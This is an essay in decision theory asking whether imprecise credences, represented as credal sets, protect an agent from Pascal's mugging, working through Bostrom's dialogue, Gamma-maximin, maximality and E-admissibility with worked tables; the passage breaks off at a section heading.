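# Do imprecise credences protect an agent from Pascal's mugging?

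## What is Pascal's mugging, and what does it mean to have an imprecise credence?

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory about claims that are almost certainly false but concern enormous stakes. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and, without offering any evidence, promises a reward or threatens a harm so large that even a tiny probability that he is telling the truth seems to outweigh the loss of the money. Nearly everyone would refuse, but the standard theory of rational choice, together with some common assumptions about value, implies that they should pay. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that the chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to live as a believer.

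An imprecise credence is a degree of belief expressed as a range instead of a single number. The philosopher Anna Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of snow in London on a New Year's Day some years off. A person might think it somewhere between 10 and 40 per cent likely and have no more exact opinion. Many philosophers and statisticians think that thin evidence calls for imprecise credences. The evidence about the stranger is very thin, so a range looks like a possible way out, because the calculation in favour of paying needs a single probability and the person may not have one.

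### The muggers of Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Pascal's mugging gets its name from a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), a man demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of threes with that many layers, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

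Yudkowsky picked the number because it is huge but easy to describe. He had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives a hypothesis the prior probability 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates it. A world containing a mugger with powers from outside a simulated universe takes a long program to specify, so its probability is tiny. But replacing a modest number of victims with 3↑↑↑↑3 adds only a few bits to the program. Each added bit halves the probability, but together they multiply the stakes by a factor too large to write out. Probability times stakes therefore grows without limit as the mugger names larger numbers.

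He worried about programs that computed their choices this way. A person would dismiss the mugger, but such a program would have no instinct to do so, and tiny differences between tiny probabilities would determine everything it did. He considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computing time or memory, and objected that the same penalty would favour the idea that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop. He offered no solution, but said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

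*Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), turned the case into a short dialogue with a promise in place of the threat and with numbers that one can multiply. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to return double its contents tomorrow, then ten times the contents. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that the man is honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times. Pascal, whose wallet holds 10 livres, sensibly replies that he would grant a one-in-1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres, but that the chance of getting 20,000 is much lower because he doubts that the man has that much money. His credence falls as the promise rises, so the bigger offer doesn't persuade him.

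So the mugger offers happiness instead, claiming magical powers that let him confer any finite amount of it. Before naming an amount, he gets Pascal to state two probabilities. Pascal puts the chance that the powers exist at one in a quadrillion (10^-15), and the chance that the mugger has them and will also keep any promise he makes, however extravagant, at one in ten quadrillion (10^-16). Because the second credence already covers every promise, a larger promise can't lower it. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day.

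To see why Pascal gives in, one needs the notion of expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how good it is for the agent, here in happy days. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Write c for the cost of paying, U for the promised gain and p for the probability that the mugger speaks the truth. Paying then has the expected utility

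p(U − c) + (1 − p)(−c) = pU − c

With Bostrom's figures, handing over the wallet has an expected utility of 10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days, and refusing has an expected utility of zero. An agent who always maximizes expected utility therefore hands over the wallet, as Pascal does in the dialogue.

The arithmetic rests on what Pascal admits about his values. He says that his utility has no upper limit, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that he neither discounts the future nor dislikes risk. The mugger remarks that he doesn't need all of these assumptions, and he is right about the ones on risk and discounting. If each further day counted for a little less than the one before, he could promise more days, so long as some finite number of them still added up to whatever total he needed. But he does need Pascal's utility to have no upper limit.

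### Why a larger promise defeats any fixed credence

Paying has a higher expected value than refusing whenever pU is greater than c, that is, whenever U is greater than c/p. At a credence of 10^-16 the threshold is 10^16 happy days, the offer that Bostrom's mugger describes as a fair deal before he improves on it. A more sceptical Pascal with a credence of 10^-20 would refuse any offer up to 10^20 days, and one with a credence of 10^-100 would refuse any offer up to 10^100. Since c/p is finite for every positive p, the mugger can always name a larger number, however sceptical Pascal is.

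Pascal could resist the mugger by assigning exactly zero credence to his claim. But a Bayesian, someone who revises credences by conditional probability, can never move away from zero, because zero divided by the probability of the evidence is still zero. Pascal would therefore stay certain that the mugger was lying even after watching him rearrange the stars.

The argument also assumes that the credence stays fixed as the promise grows. If the credence shrank at least as fast as the promise grew, pU would stay below some limit, and with fast enough shrinkage that limit could be under c. Pascal did something like this with the 20,000 livres, on the grounds that the man probably lacked the money. This is harder to justify with happy days, because that reason has no obvious counterpart for someone who either has unlimited magic or has none. Yudkowsky's point about program length adds to the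 difficulty, since on at least one respectable account of prior probability, the credence does not shrink nearly fast enough.

Pascal's mugging differs from Pascal's wager in that its payoffs are finite. In the wager the prize is infinite, and any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so every course of action with some chance of heaven looks equally good. Critics of the wager can therefore blame the mathematics of infinite values. When Pascal tries this in Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger replies that his powers are "strictly finite". Yudkowsky noted that infinite expectations from rival gods are all the same size, so it is easy to argue that they cancel, whereas a small imbalance between two finite expectations remains, and 3↑↑↑↑3 times a small imbalance is still vast. Imprecise credences have also been used to reply to the wager, but the mugging is a harder test for them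 because its finite sums are well defined.

Philosophers now discuss the general pattern under the name of fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, frames the choice as one between a guarantee of modest value and a tiny probability of arbitrarily large value. As a thesis, fanaticism claims that the gamble wins once its prize is large enough:

for every v > 0 and every ε > 0 there is a finite V such that (V with probability ε, otherwise 0) is better than (v for certain)

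Here v is the sure good, ε the probability and V the prize. If utility has no upper bound, maximising expected utility implies fanaticism, because a probability ε of any V above v/ε has higher expected utility than v. If utility has an upper bound M, fanaticism no longer follows, because no prize is big enough when ε is smaller than v/M. Bostrom's Pascal makes a fanatical trade with v equal to one day and ε equal to 10^-16. Yudkowsky's case relies on the negative version of fanaticism, on which a sure small loss is better than a tiny probability of a sufficiently terrible one. Wilkinson argues that avoiding fanaticism also has serious problems. Whether imprecise credences escape those arguments is a separate question from whether they protect an agent in a single mugging.

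### Credences that are not single numbers

The mugger asks, "But tell me, how low a probability exactly?" and Pascal gives him a figure. Pascal's only evidence is the man's word and his pale face, dark eyes and black clothes, which the mugger presents as signs of an Operator of the Seventh Dimension. This evidence does not favour 10^-16 over 10^-17 or 3 × 10^-19, yet the verdict depends on which figure Pascal uses. The offer is worth 99 days at 10^-16 and minus nine tenths of a day at 10^-19.

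Theories of imprecise probability reject the requirement that a person's credence in a claim be a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) opens with the proposition that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 seems a reasonable credence, it is unclear why 0.75001 would not be. The usual model represents a person's opinion by a set of probability functions instead of just one. This set is called the credal set, or sometimes a representor. Whatever is true of every function in the set is true of the person's opinion. If every function makes snow in January more likely than snow in June, then the person thinks it more likely. If the functions differ on which of two claims is more probable, the person has no settled view on that comparison.

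A claim's lower probability is the smallest value that any function in the credal set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the largest. (If the values approach a limit without reaching it, that limit is used instead.) When a person learns something, each function in the set updates by conditional probability, and the updated functions form the new set. The set also contains information about how claims are related, which the lower and upper probabilities leave out. But the payoffs in the mugging depend only on whether the mugger is telling the truth, so that claim's lower probability a and upper probability b are enough to work with.

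The standard motivation for imprecise credences comes from comparing two coins. Someone knows that one coin is fair and has seen about half of a hundred tosses land heads, but she knows nothing about the other coin. A single probability function gives heads 0.5 for both, even though this value is based on evidence for the fair coin and only on the lack of any reason to favour either side for the unknown one. A credal set can distinguish the two cases by giving the single value 0.5 for the fair coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the unknown one. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise credences, calls what the single number leaves out the weight of the evidence, as opposed to its balance.

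Sometimes there is no symmetry to suggest a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Adam Elga's case of a stranger who pulls three things from a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-size tube of toothpaste. How probable is it that the next object will be toothpaste? The mugger is more like this bag than like the coin, because there is no reference class of Seventh Dimension operators from which to estimate their reliability. Isaac Levi, who introduced the term "credal set", thought that refusing to give a number can come from clear thinking about such evidence rather than from confusion about one's own mind. He wrote that a numerically exact judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary", in a passage quoted in the Encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

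Imprecise credences can defend Pascal against the mugger only if they are imprecise in Levi's sense, meaning that he has no exact credence. If he has an exact credence but cannot tell what it is, then one function in the range is his real opinion, and the rational act for him is whichever maximises expected utility under that function. So there is a fact about whether he ought to pay, even if he does not know it.

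People also choose as if the distinction between the two coins mattered. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No one who maximises expected utility with a single probability function can have both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse, since yellow wins under both of the bets being compared. An agent can have both preferences if they give red a probability of exactly 1/3, let the probability of blue range from 0 to 2/3, and rank bets by their lowest expected value. For a prize of one unit, the lowest expected value is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

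One reply from defenders of precise credences is that the difference between the coins shows up in how credences respond to evidence. One more head hardly changes the credence about the coin already tossed a hundred times, but it changes the credence about the other coin a good deal. The Encyclopedia grants this but notes that it gives no reason to prefer betting on the fair coin now. Miriam Schoenfield, as the Encyclopedia reports, argues that evidence always supports a precise credence and that people may lack one only because their powers of calculation are limited. If she is right, an agent with greater powers of calculation would have a precise credence in the mugger's claim, so imprecision would not protect that agent.

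Those who accept imprecise credences also disagree about whether rationality ever requires them. On Mahtani's account of the dispute, Joyce holds that a person's credence should be no sharper than the evidence warrants, so an exact 0.35 for that New Year's snow is a mistake. Others merely permit ranges and would accept the exact 0.35. On the permissive view, a Pascal with an exact credence of 10^-16 has made no error in belief, and he still owes the mugger his wallet. One could fault him for giving the mugger an exact number only on something like Joyce's view.

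### The two offers as tables

Suppose, then, that Pascal's probability for the mugger's truthfulness lies in the range from a = 10^-20 to b = 10^-16. The upper end is the figure in Bostrom's dialogue, and the lower end is ten thousand times smaller. The alley does not supply these two numbers any more than it supplied the one, which is a real weakness in the model, although it is less damaging if the conclusions survive moderate changes in the ends. Paying costs c = 1 happy day. In the promise mugging the stranger offers U = 10^18 happy days if Pascal pays:

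| Promise mugging | Mugger truthful (probability p) | Mugger lying (probability 1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | U − c = 10^18 − 1 | −c = −1 | pU − c |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the threat mugging he announces a loss of T = 10^18 happy days if Pascal refuses:

| Threat mugging | Mugger truthful (probability p) | Mugger lying (probability 1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
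| Pay | −c = −1 | −c = −1 | −c |
| Refuse | −T = −10^18 | 0 | −pT |

"Truthful" means that the mugger has the powers he claims and would do what he says whatever Pascal decides, so Pascal's choice does not affect p. The tables also leave out other beings who might reward a refusal or punish a payment, which is a contestable simplification.

In both tables, paying is better if the mugger is truthful and worse if he is lying, so Pascal cannot decide without probabilities. The expected advantage of paying over refusing is pU − c in the promise case and pT − c in the threat case, and these are equal when U equals T. The advantage is zero at p = 10^-18, which falls inside the range. Paying is worse by 0.99 days at the lower end of the range and better by 99 days at the upper end. For an agent with a single credence, the two muggings are the same problem, because subtracting 10^18 from both entries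 in the "truthful" column of the promise table produces the threat table, and subtracting the same amount from both entries in a column never changes which act has the higher expected utility.

The range is less than 10^-16 wide, which would be too narrow to be worth modeling for a coin toss. It matters here because the stakes are so large that the expected payoff differs by about 100 happy days between the two ends.

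### Three rules for choosing with a range

When every function in a credal set favours the same act, an agent can take that act. The functions in Pascal's set favour different acts, and theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Troffaes (2018) compares the main ones in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. In the formulas below, K is the credal set, P is any probability function in it, and E_P(x) is the expected utility of act x under P.

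Gamma-maximin is the cautious rule: choose the act x with the highest value of

min over P in K of E_P(x)

Gamma-maximin rates each act by its worst expected utility and chooses the act with the highest rating. An agent who follows it still multiplies outcomes by probabilities, and is pessimistic only about which probabilities to use, not about which outcome will occur. Mahtani illustrates the rule with a bet that costs £5 and returns £10 if it rains, for someone whose credence in rain runs from 0.4 to 0.8. The bet's expected value runs from −£1 to £3. Declining is worth £0 whatever the probability of rain, which is better than −£1, so the agent declines.

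Maximality, which Troffaes takes from the statistician Peter Walley, is more lenient. An act x is permitted when

for every alternative y there is some P in K with E_P(x) ≥ E_P(y)

The agent may choose any act unless some single alternative does better under every function in the set. In the rain example, the agent may either accept or decline, because each does better than the other over part of the range.

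E-admissibility, the rule associated with Levi and with the earlier statistician I. J. Good, permits an act x only when

there is some P in K such that E_P(x) ≥ E_P(y) for every alternative y

The agent may do whatever an ordinary expected-utility maximiser could do with one of the credences in the set.

The formulas for maximality and E-admissibility contain the same pieces in a different order. Under maximality an act may survive comparison with one rival thanks to one probability function and with another rival thanks to a different function. E-admissibility requires one function to do all the work. Three of the gambles in Troffaes's main example bring out the difference. A coin has a chance of heads somewhere between 28 and 70 per cent, and the agent may choose one of these:

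| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected value at 28% heads | Expected value at 70% heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails bet | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| Mixed bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| Sure payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Under Gamma-maximin the agent takes the sure payment, since its worst expected value is 2.35, compared with 2.28 for the mixed bet and 1.20 for the tails bet. Maximality permits all three gambles. The tails bet beats the sure payment only when the chance of heads is below about 41 per cent, and the mixed bet beats it only when the chance is above 35 per cent, so neither beats it across the whole range. E-admissibility excludes the sure payment, because at least one of the two bets beats it at every chance of heads. Troffaes supports this exclusion by noting that an agent who picks the tails bet with probability 20 per cent and the mixed bet with probability 80 per cent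 has an expected value of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than the sure 2.35.

The logician Jasper De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, points out that every E-admissible act is also maximal, so maximality is the more permissive rule. He adds that when a rule permits several acts, this may mean only that the available information gives no basis for choosing among them, not necessarily that they are equally good. An agent who finds two acts equally good will switch from one to the other for the smallest bonus, whereas an agent who cannot compare them may rationally turn it down.

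If the credal set K has a single member P, all three rules reduce to maximising expected utility. The minimum expected utility of an act x over K is then E_P(x), so under Gamma-maximin the agent maximises E_P(x). Because P is the only function in K, maximality and E-admissibility both permit exactly the acts whose expected utility under P is at least as high as that of every alternative. The imprecise theories thus include ordinary decision theory as a special case and depart from it only where the credences are imprecise. If the mugger were selling a ticket in a fair lottery with 10^16 tickets and a prize of 10^18 happy days, every function in the set would assign the same probability to winning, and Pascal would buy the ticket under all three rules.

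Maximality and E-admissibility also agree whenever there are exactly two options. If y is the only alternative to x, the order of "for every alternative" and "there is some P" makes no difference. Both rules then permit x exactly when some P in the set makes x at least as good as y. Pascal can only pay or refuse, so the two rules must give him the same answer unless he gains a third option, such as a rival offer from a second mugger.

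The mugger in Bostrom's dialogue relies on Pascal having a single credence from which to calculate an expected value. A credal set that straddles the break-even point blocks that step, because Pascal can truthfully say only that his credence lies between 10^-20 and 10^-16. But he must still decide whether to hand over his wallet, and any rule he follows will multiply some numbers from that range by 10^18. This leaves open whether the range removes the reason to pay or only moves it into the choice of rule or endpoints.

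## Does judging acts by their worst expected value stop the agent from paying?

It depends on whether the mugger makes a promise or a threat. An agent who follows Gamma-maximin ranks acts by their lowest expected utility. At the standard values, this agent refuses to pay when the mugger promises a reward, but pays when the mugger threatens a harm of the same size.

In the promise mugging, refusing is worth zero at every probability in the range. Paying is worth pU − c, which rises with p and is therefore lowest at the lower probability a. Pascal pays only if

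aU − c > 0, that is, U > c/a

With a = 10^-20 and U = 10^18, the lowest expected value of paying is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 happy days, and he keeps his wallet. At 10^20 days the two acts tie. If the mugger goes up to 10^21, the lowest expected value of paying becomes 10 − 1 = 9 days, and Pascal hands the wallet over. Bostrom's Pascal, with his single credence of 10^-16, had a break-even point of 10^16 days, so the range has made his wallet ten thousand times more expensive. It has not put it out of reach, because the mugger can still name a larger number. (An agent with a equal to zero would refuse every finite promise, though he would pay for this in how he learns from evidence.)

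In the threat mugging it is paying that has a fixed value, −c, while refusing is worth −pT, which is lowest at the upper probability b. Pascal therefore pays whenever

bT > c, that is, T > c/b

At the standard values, paying has a worst expected value of −1 and refusing has one of −100, so the agent pays. He would pay to avert any threat above 10^16 happy days, the same break-even point as for Bostrom's Pascal. In *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?* (2003), Craig Duncan derived a condition of the same form for a god who punishes unbelief, comparing the upper probability with the ratio of two losses.

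The table gives the break-even points, in happy days, for several agents who stand to lose one happy day by paying.

| Agent | Pays for a promise above | Pays to avert a threat above |
|---|---|---|
| Single credence 10^-20 | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| Single credence 10^-18 | 10^18 | 10^18 |
| Single credence 10^-16 | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Gamma-maximin, range 10^-20 to 10^-16 | 10^20 | 10^16 |
| Gamma-maximin, range 10^-24 to 10^-12 | 10^24 | 10^12 |
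| Gamma-maximin, range 0 to 1 | no finite amount | 1 |

A wider range of credences makes the agent less willing to act on promises and more willing to give in to threats. In the last row, the agent has no information about the mugger. Troffaes notes that Gamma-maximin then coincides with the older maximin rule, which ranks acts by their worst possible outcome. Such an agent would ignore every promise, but would give up one happy day whenever someone threatened to take away two.

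The Gamma-maximin agent, whose range of credences contains both 10^-17 and 10^-19, refuses the promise but pays when threatened. No agent with a single credence does this. At stakes of 10^18, an agent with a credence of 10^-17 pays in both muggings, and one with a credence of 10^-19 refuses in both. A mugger who knows that his victim follows the Gamma-maximin rule will therefore make a threat instead of a promise.

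### A constant in one column

Subtracting 10^18 from the "truthful" column turns the promise table into the threat table. For an agent with a single credence, this doesn't change which act has the higher expected value.

Under Gamma-maximin the subtraction matters because it changes which probability of honesty is the worst one. In the promise table, Pascal never does worse if the mugger is honest, so the worst probability is a, the lowest in the range. In the threat table, he never does better if the mugger is honest, so the worst probability is b, the highest. In these two problems he therefore acts as if his credence were a when he hears promises and b when he hears threats. Troffaes describes Gamma-maximin as a game against nature, in which nature picks the probability that hurts the agent most. Nature can hurt Pascal only if he pays in the promise mugging, and only if he refuses in the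 threat mugging.

Paying to avert a threat can also be seen as insurance, because Pascal's expected utility then no longer depends on a probability he can't pin down. If he pays for a promised reward, his expected utility does depend on such a probability. Gamma-maximin favors acts that avoid this dependence, so it favors paying when the mugger makes a threat and keeping the wallet when he makes a promise.

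An old axiom holds that if two decision problems are alike except that every act yields k more in one state (one column of the decision table), the same acts should be optimal in both. The economist Eric Maskin, in his survey *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979), calls this "column linearity" and attributes it to the mathematician John Milnor, who studied rules for choice without probabilities in *Games Against Nature* (1951). TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) present the axiom as "bonus invariance", the principle that a bonus or penalty that comes with a state of nature, whatever one chooses, should not affect the choice. According to the slides, the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule violates it.

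Accepting column linearity can cause problems too. Maskin reports a theorem of Milnor's that only the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all states as equally probable, satisfies column linearity together with a complete ranking of acts, a mild dominance condition and the requirement that the labels of states make no difference. In the alley, this principle gives the mugger a one-half chance of being honest, so Pascal would pay for any promise above two happy days. The theorem concerns complete ignorance, and Pascal knows something about men who claim magical powers. Still, someone who wants column linearity without a single probability has to give up one of the other conditions, and the obvious candidate is the complete ranking of acts.

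### Telling a promise from a threat

If Gamma-maximin gives opposite answers to promises and threats, an agent who uses it needs to know which one he is facing. Suppose the mugger says, "Those 10^18 happy days are already yours, and I'll confiscate them unless you pay." The offer now sounds like a threat. But if Pascal adds up the happy days he would have in each case, he gets 10^18 − 1 if he pays an honest mugger and none if he refuses. These totals are the same as for the promise, so he should still refuse. The new wording changes his answer only if he measures gains and losses from the mugger's baseline.

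This answer requires one zero point for both columns, so Pascal must be able to compare a happy day in a world where the Seventh Dimension sends out operators with a happy day in a world where it doesn't. Troffaes assumes this when he expresses all gains on a fixed utility scale across all states. Given that assumption, the two muggings do differ. If Pascal keeps his wallet, his prospects in the threat mugging are far worse with an honest mugger than with a liar, while in the promise mugging they are equal.

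The mugger can get round this by changing the facts he alleges rather than the wording. Suppose he says that, if he is what he claims to be, a cosmic levy will cost Pascal 10^18 happy days whatever Pascal does. He cannot stop the levy, but without making any threat he offers Pascal 10^18 happy days in exchange for the wallet. If the mugger is honest, Pascal ends up at −1 by paying and −10^18 by refusing, and if he is lying, Pascal ends up at −1 by paying and 0 by refusing. These are the payoffs in the threat table, so under Gamma-maximin Pascal pays. The longer story is less probable than the shorter one, which helps Pascal a little, but the upper probability would have to fall a hundredfold, to 10^-18, before he could refuse.

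Pascal may supply the levy himself. The promise table puts a zero where the mugger is honest and Pascal refuses, which amounts to assuming that a world with such beings in it would otherwise be no better or worse for him than the ordinary one. Suppose he thinks it would be worse by 10^16 happy days, one per cent of what the mugger is offering. Refusing then has a lowest expected value of −1, and paying has one of about −0.99, so he pays. His answer to a plain promise therefore depends on how he imagines things that the mugger never mentioned and that neither of them can affect. (The theorems on fanaticism also turn on facts of this kind, about remote parts of the universe.)

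He could try to avoid this by scoring each act by the difference it makes compared with keeping the wallet. Refusing then scores zero in both columns of both tables, the threat table becomes the same as the promise table, and he refuses at the standard values in both muggings. This protects him only while he has the wallet. Suppose a mugger picks his pocket and then announces that Pascal will receive 10^18 happy days unless he asks for the wallet back. Compared with leaving things as they are, asking for it back has the expected value c − pU, which is 1 − 100 = −99 at the upper probability, so Pascal lets the mugger keep it. An agent who scores acts this way stays with whatever arrangement he finds himself in, so a mugger can succeed by taking the wallet before making the promise.

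### The case for the rule

Gamma-maximin has a respectable defence, and the best-known version is Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1989). The paper starts from Ellsberg's two-urn problem. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. When offered $100 for guessing the colour of a ball, people tend to be indifferent between red and black within each urn but prefer to bet on the known urn. No single probability function fits this pattern, since it would have to give red and black each a probability below one half in the unknown urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people have too little information about that urn to settle on one function, so they consider a set of them and judge each bet by its minimum expected utility across the set.

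Their theorem gives the axioms that are equivalent to choosing in this way. Preferences must rank all acts consistently and without sudden jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall. These conditions are standard, and the theory departs from expected utility in the other two axioms.

- **Certainty-independence.** If f is better than g, then a lottery between f and some constant act h is better than the same lottery between g and h, and conversely. Ordinary expected utility theory demands this for every act h, constant or not.
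- **Uncertainty aversion.** If f and g are equally good, a lottery between them is at least as good as either.

An agent satisfies all the axioms exactly when he ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability functions. If he is not indifferent between all acts, only one closed and convex set represents his ranking in this way.

Uncertainty aversion can make hedging worthwhile. Suppose the mugger splits his offer, promising 5 × 10^17 happy days if Pascal pays and threatening to take away as many if he refuses. The lowest expected value of paying is −0.995, and that of refusing is −50. But if Pascal lets a fair coin decide, the possible gain and the possible loss cancel at every probability in the range, and his expected loss is half a day. Under Gamma-maximin he should toss the coin. Someone who maximizes expected utility with a single credence never does better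 by tossing a coin than by choosing the better act.

Certainty-independence implies that Pascal's choices stay the same if he wakes up with a thousand extra happy days in every state, because the addition is constant. The axiom doesn't cover the levy, which falls on him only if the mugger is honest. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the usual axiom because it leaves no room for hedging. The difference between the two muggings follows from making that room, since an agent who wants to hedge against an unknown probability has to care about what he already stands to lose if the mugger is honest.

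There is also a practical argument for judging acts by their lowest expected utility, since Pascal has to choose even when the probability functions in his set disagree. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects two standards of choice that can share a single set of probability functions. Choosing f over g is "objectively rational" if f does at least as well under every function in the set, and "subjectively rational" if f's lowest expected utility is at least as high as g's. At the standard values, paying does better under some functions and refusing under others, so neither is objectively rational, but the subjective standard still gives Pascal an answer.

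Ellsberg's choices show that many people dislike betting on odds they don't know. That dislike would lead them to refuse a mugger who promises a reward, but it would equally lead them to pay a mugger to insure against a threat. So if the urns support refusing the promise, they also support giving in to the threat.

### Objections to the rule

One complaint about maximin rules is that they ignore everything except the worst case. Duncan illustrates it with two lotteries. The first pays $100 if a red ball comes up and $200 otherwise, while the second pays $99 if a red ball comes up and $10,000 otherwise. An agent who looks only at the worst outcome chooses the first because its worst outcome is one dollar better. Gamma-maximin applies the same caution to expected values. Consider a business venture that costs 1 and returns 15, with a chance of success somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent. Its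 expected value runs from −0.25 to 6.5, and the agent turns it down because the lowest value is negative. He would turn down a promise of 7.5 × 10^19 happy days by exactly the same margin. Most people will find the second refusal sensible and the first one timid, but the rule requires both because it considers only the worst expected value, aU − c. His refusal of the mugger therefore doesn't come from any special suspicion of tiny probabilities.

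Duncan reports that John Rawls thought maximin reasonable only if the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the worst case of the chosen option is still satisfactory, and the worst cases of the rejected options are intolerable. Rawls meant the worst outcomes, but Duncan applies the conditions to expectations, and they can be applied to Pascal's mugging in the same way. When Pascal turns down a promise, he avoids at worst an expected loss of less than one happy day, which is hardly intolerable. When he gives in to a threat, he loses one day for certain, and the worst expectation he avoids gets worse without limit as the threat grows. Rawls's conditions would therefore support Gamma-maximin in the mugging where Pascal pays but not in the one where he refuses, which is the opposite of what someone who hoped the rule would protect him needs.

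According to Troffaes, the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld compared Gamma-maximin with E-admissibility and argued against Gamma-maximin for decisions taken in sequence. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues trace the problem to Gamma-maximin's violation of the full independence axiom, which E-admissibility respects.

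An agent who judges acts by their worst expected value can plan to pay a mugger and then refuse when the time comes. For example, a mugger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he will promise Pascal 10^18 happy days for the wallet. If it lands tails, he will make no offer and, if he has his powers, will take 10^18 happy days away. Before the toss, Pascal decides what to do on heads. If he plans to pay, the possible gain on heads offsets the possible loss on tails, so his expected utility is −0.5 whatever the probability p that the mugger has his powers. If he plans to refuse, his expected utility is −p × 10^18/2, which is −50 at the upper probability. So he plans to pay. When the coin lands heads, he faces the ordinary promise mugging, in which paying has a lowest expected value of −0.99 against zero for refusing, and he refuses.

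He has abandoned his plan, though nothing he has learned bears on the mugger's honesty. If he can foresee this before the toss, he would give up almost 49.5 happy days to have to answer without seeing the coin. An agent with a single credence never has such a reason to avoid free information. Similarly, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems*, find that in a wide class of problems about choosing a treatment from data that only partly settle its effects, a policymaker who maximizes worst-case welfare does best to ignore the data.

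A defender could reply that Pascal should keep to his plan, but then he pays a mugger who has only made him a promise, because of a harm that the coin has already ruled out. He could instead accept that he will sometimes abandon his plans. Schervish and colleagues offer some reassurance by proving that a finite number of bets cannot add up to a certain loss if a Gamma-maximin agent would definitely take each one over no bet at all. The rule doesn't expose him to a money pump in that sense, although it does make him inconsistent over time.

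Isaac Levi objects to letting the worst case decide on its own. In his theory, an agent first keeps only the E-admissible acts, those that some probability function in the set recommends, and then uses security to choose among them. With three or more options, this can rule out a Gamma-maximin agent's choice, such as the sure payment in Troffaes's coin example. With only two options it can't, because the act with the higher minimum expected value does at least as well as its rival under the probability function that is worst for the rival. In both muggings, paying and refusing are both E-admissible at the standard values, so Levi's agent chooses by security. Whether he measures security by the lowest expected value or by the worst possible outcome, he keeps his wallet when the mugger makes a promise and hands it over when the mugger makes a threat.

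## Do maximality and E-admissibility make payment optional?

Maximality and E-admissibility make payment optional only while the stakes lie between two limits. Below the lower limit Pascal must keep his wallet, and above the upper limit he must hand it over.

With only two acts to choose from, both rules permit an act if some probability in the range makes it at least as good as the other. The advantage of paying, pU − c, grows with p. So Pascal may pay if this advantage is zero or more at the upper probability b, and he may refuse if it is zero or less at the lower probability a. That gives three zones:

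- If bU < c, he must refuse.
- If aU ≤ c ≤ bU, he may do either.
- If aU > c, he must pay.

With c = 1 and the standard range, the limits are 10^16 and 10^20 happy days. The table shows a mugger who keeps adding a zero to his promise.

| Promise U | Advantage of paying at p = 10^-20 | Advantage of paying at p = 10^-16 | What Pascal may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | −0.99999 | −0.9 | Refuse |
| 10^16 | −0.9999 | 0 | Either |
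| 10^17 | −0.999 | 9 | Either |
| 10^18 | −0.99 | 99 | Either |
| 10^19 | −0.9 | 999 | Either |
| 10^20 | 0 | 9,999 | Either |
| 10^21 | 9 | 99,999 | Pay |

At 10^16, paying can at best tie with refusing, and Pascal may pay only because a tie is enough to make paying permissible. If his probabilities came arbitrarily close to 10^-16 without reaching it, he would have to refuse at 10^16.

Pascal may refuse exactly the promises that someone with the single credence 10^-20 could refuse, so the range protects him no better than its lowest credence would alone. He doesn't have to claim that 10^-20 is the right figure, but he also can't conclude, as someone with that credence would, that paying for a promise of 10^18 days would be a mistake. The mugger has already raised the promise from 10^15 to 10^18 days just by talking, and raising it to 10^21 would make paying obligatory.

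The same table applies to threats. The advantage of paying to avert a loss T is pT − c, so Pascal must refuse if T is below 10^16, may pay or refuse if it is between 10^16 and 10^20, and must pay if it is larger. Both rules compare acts by the difference between them under one probability function at a time, so anything added to both acts in the same column cancels out. The cosmic levy and the reworded promise therefore do not affect what he may do. Pascal now satisfies column linearity but, as Milnor's theorem suggested, no longer has a complete ranking of his acts. Between the two limits, both rules let him pay or refuse, whereas Gamma-maximin required him to refuse promises and pay to avert threats.

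### One wallet and two muggers
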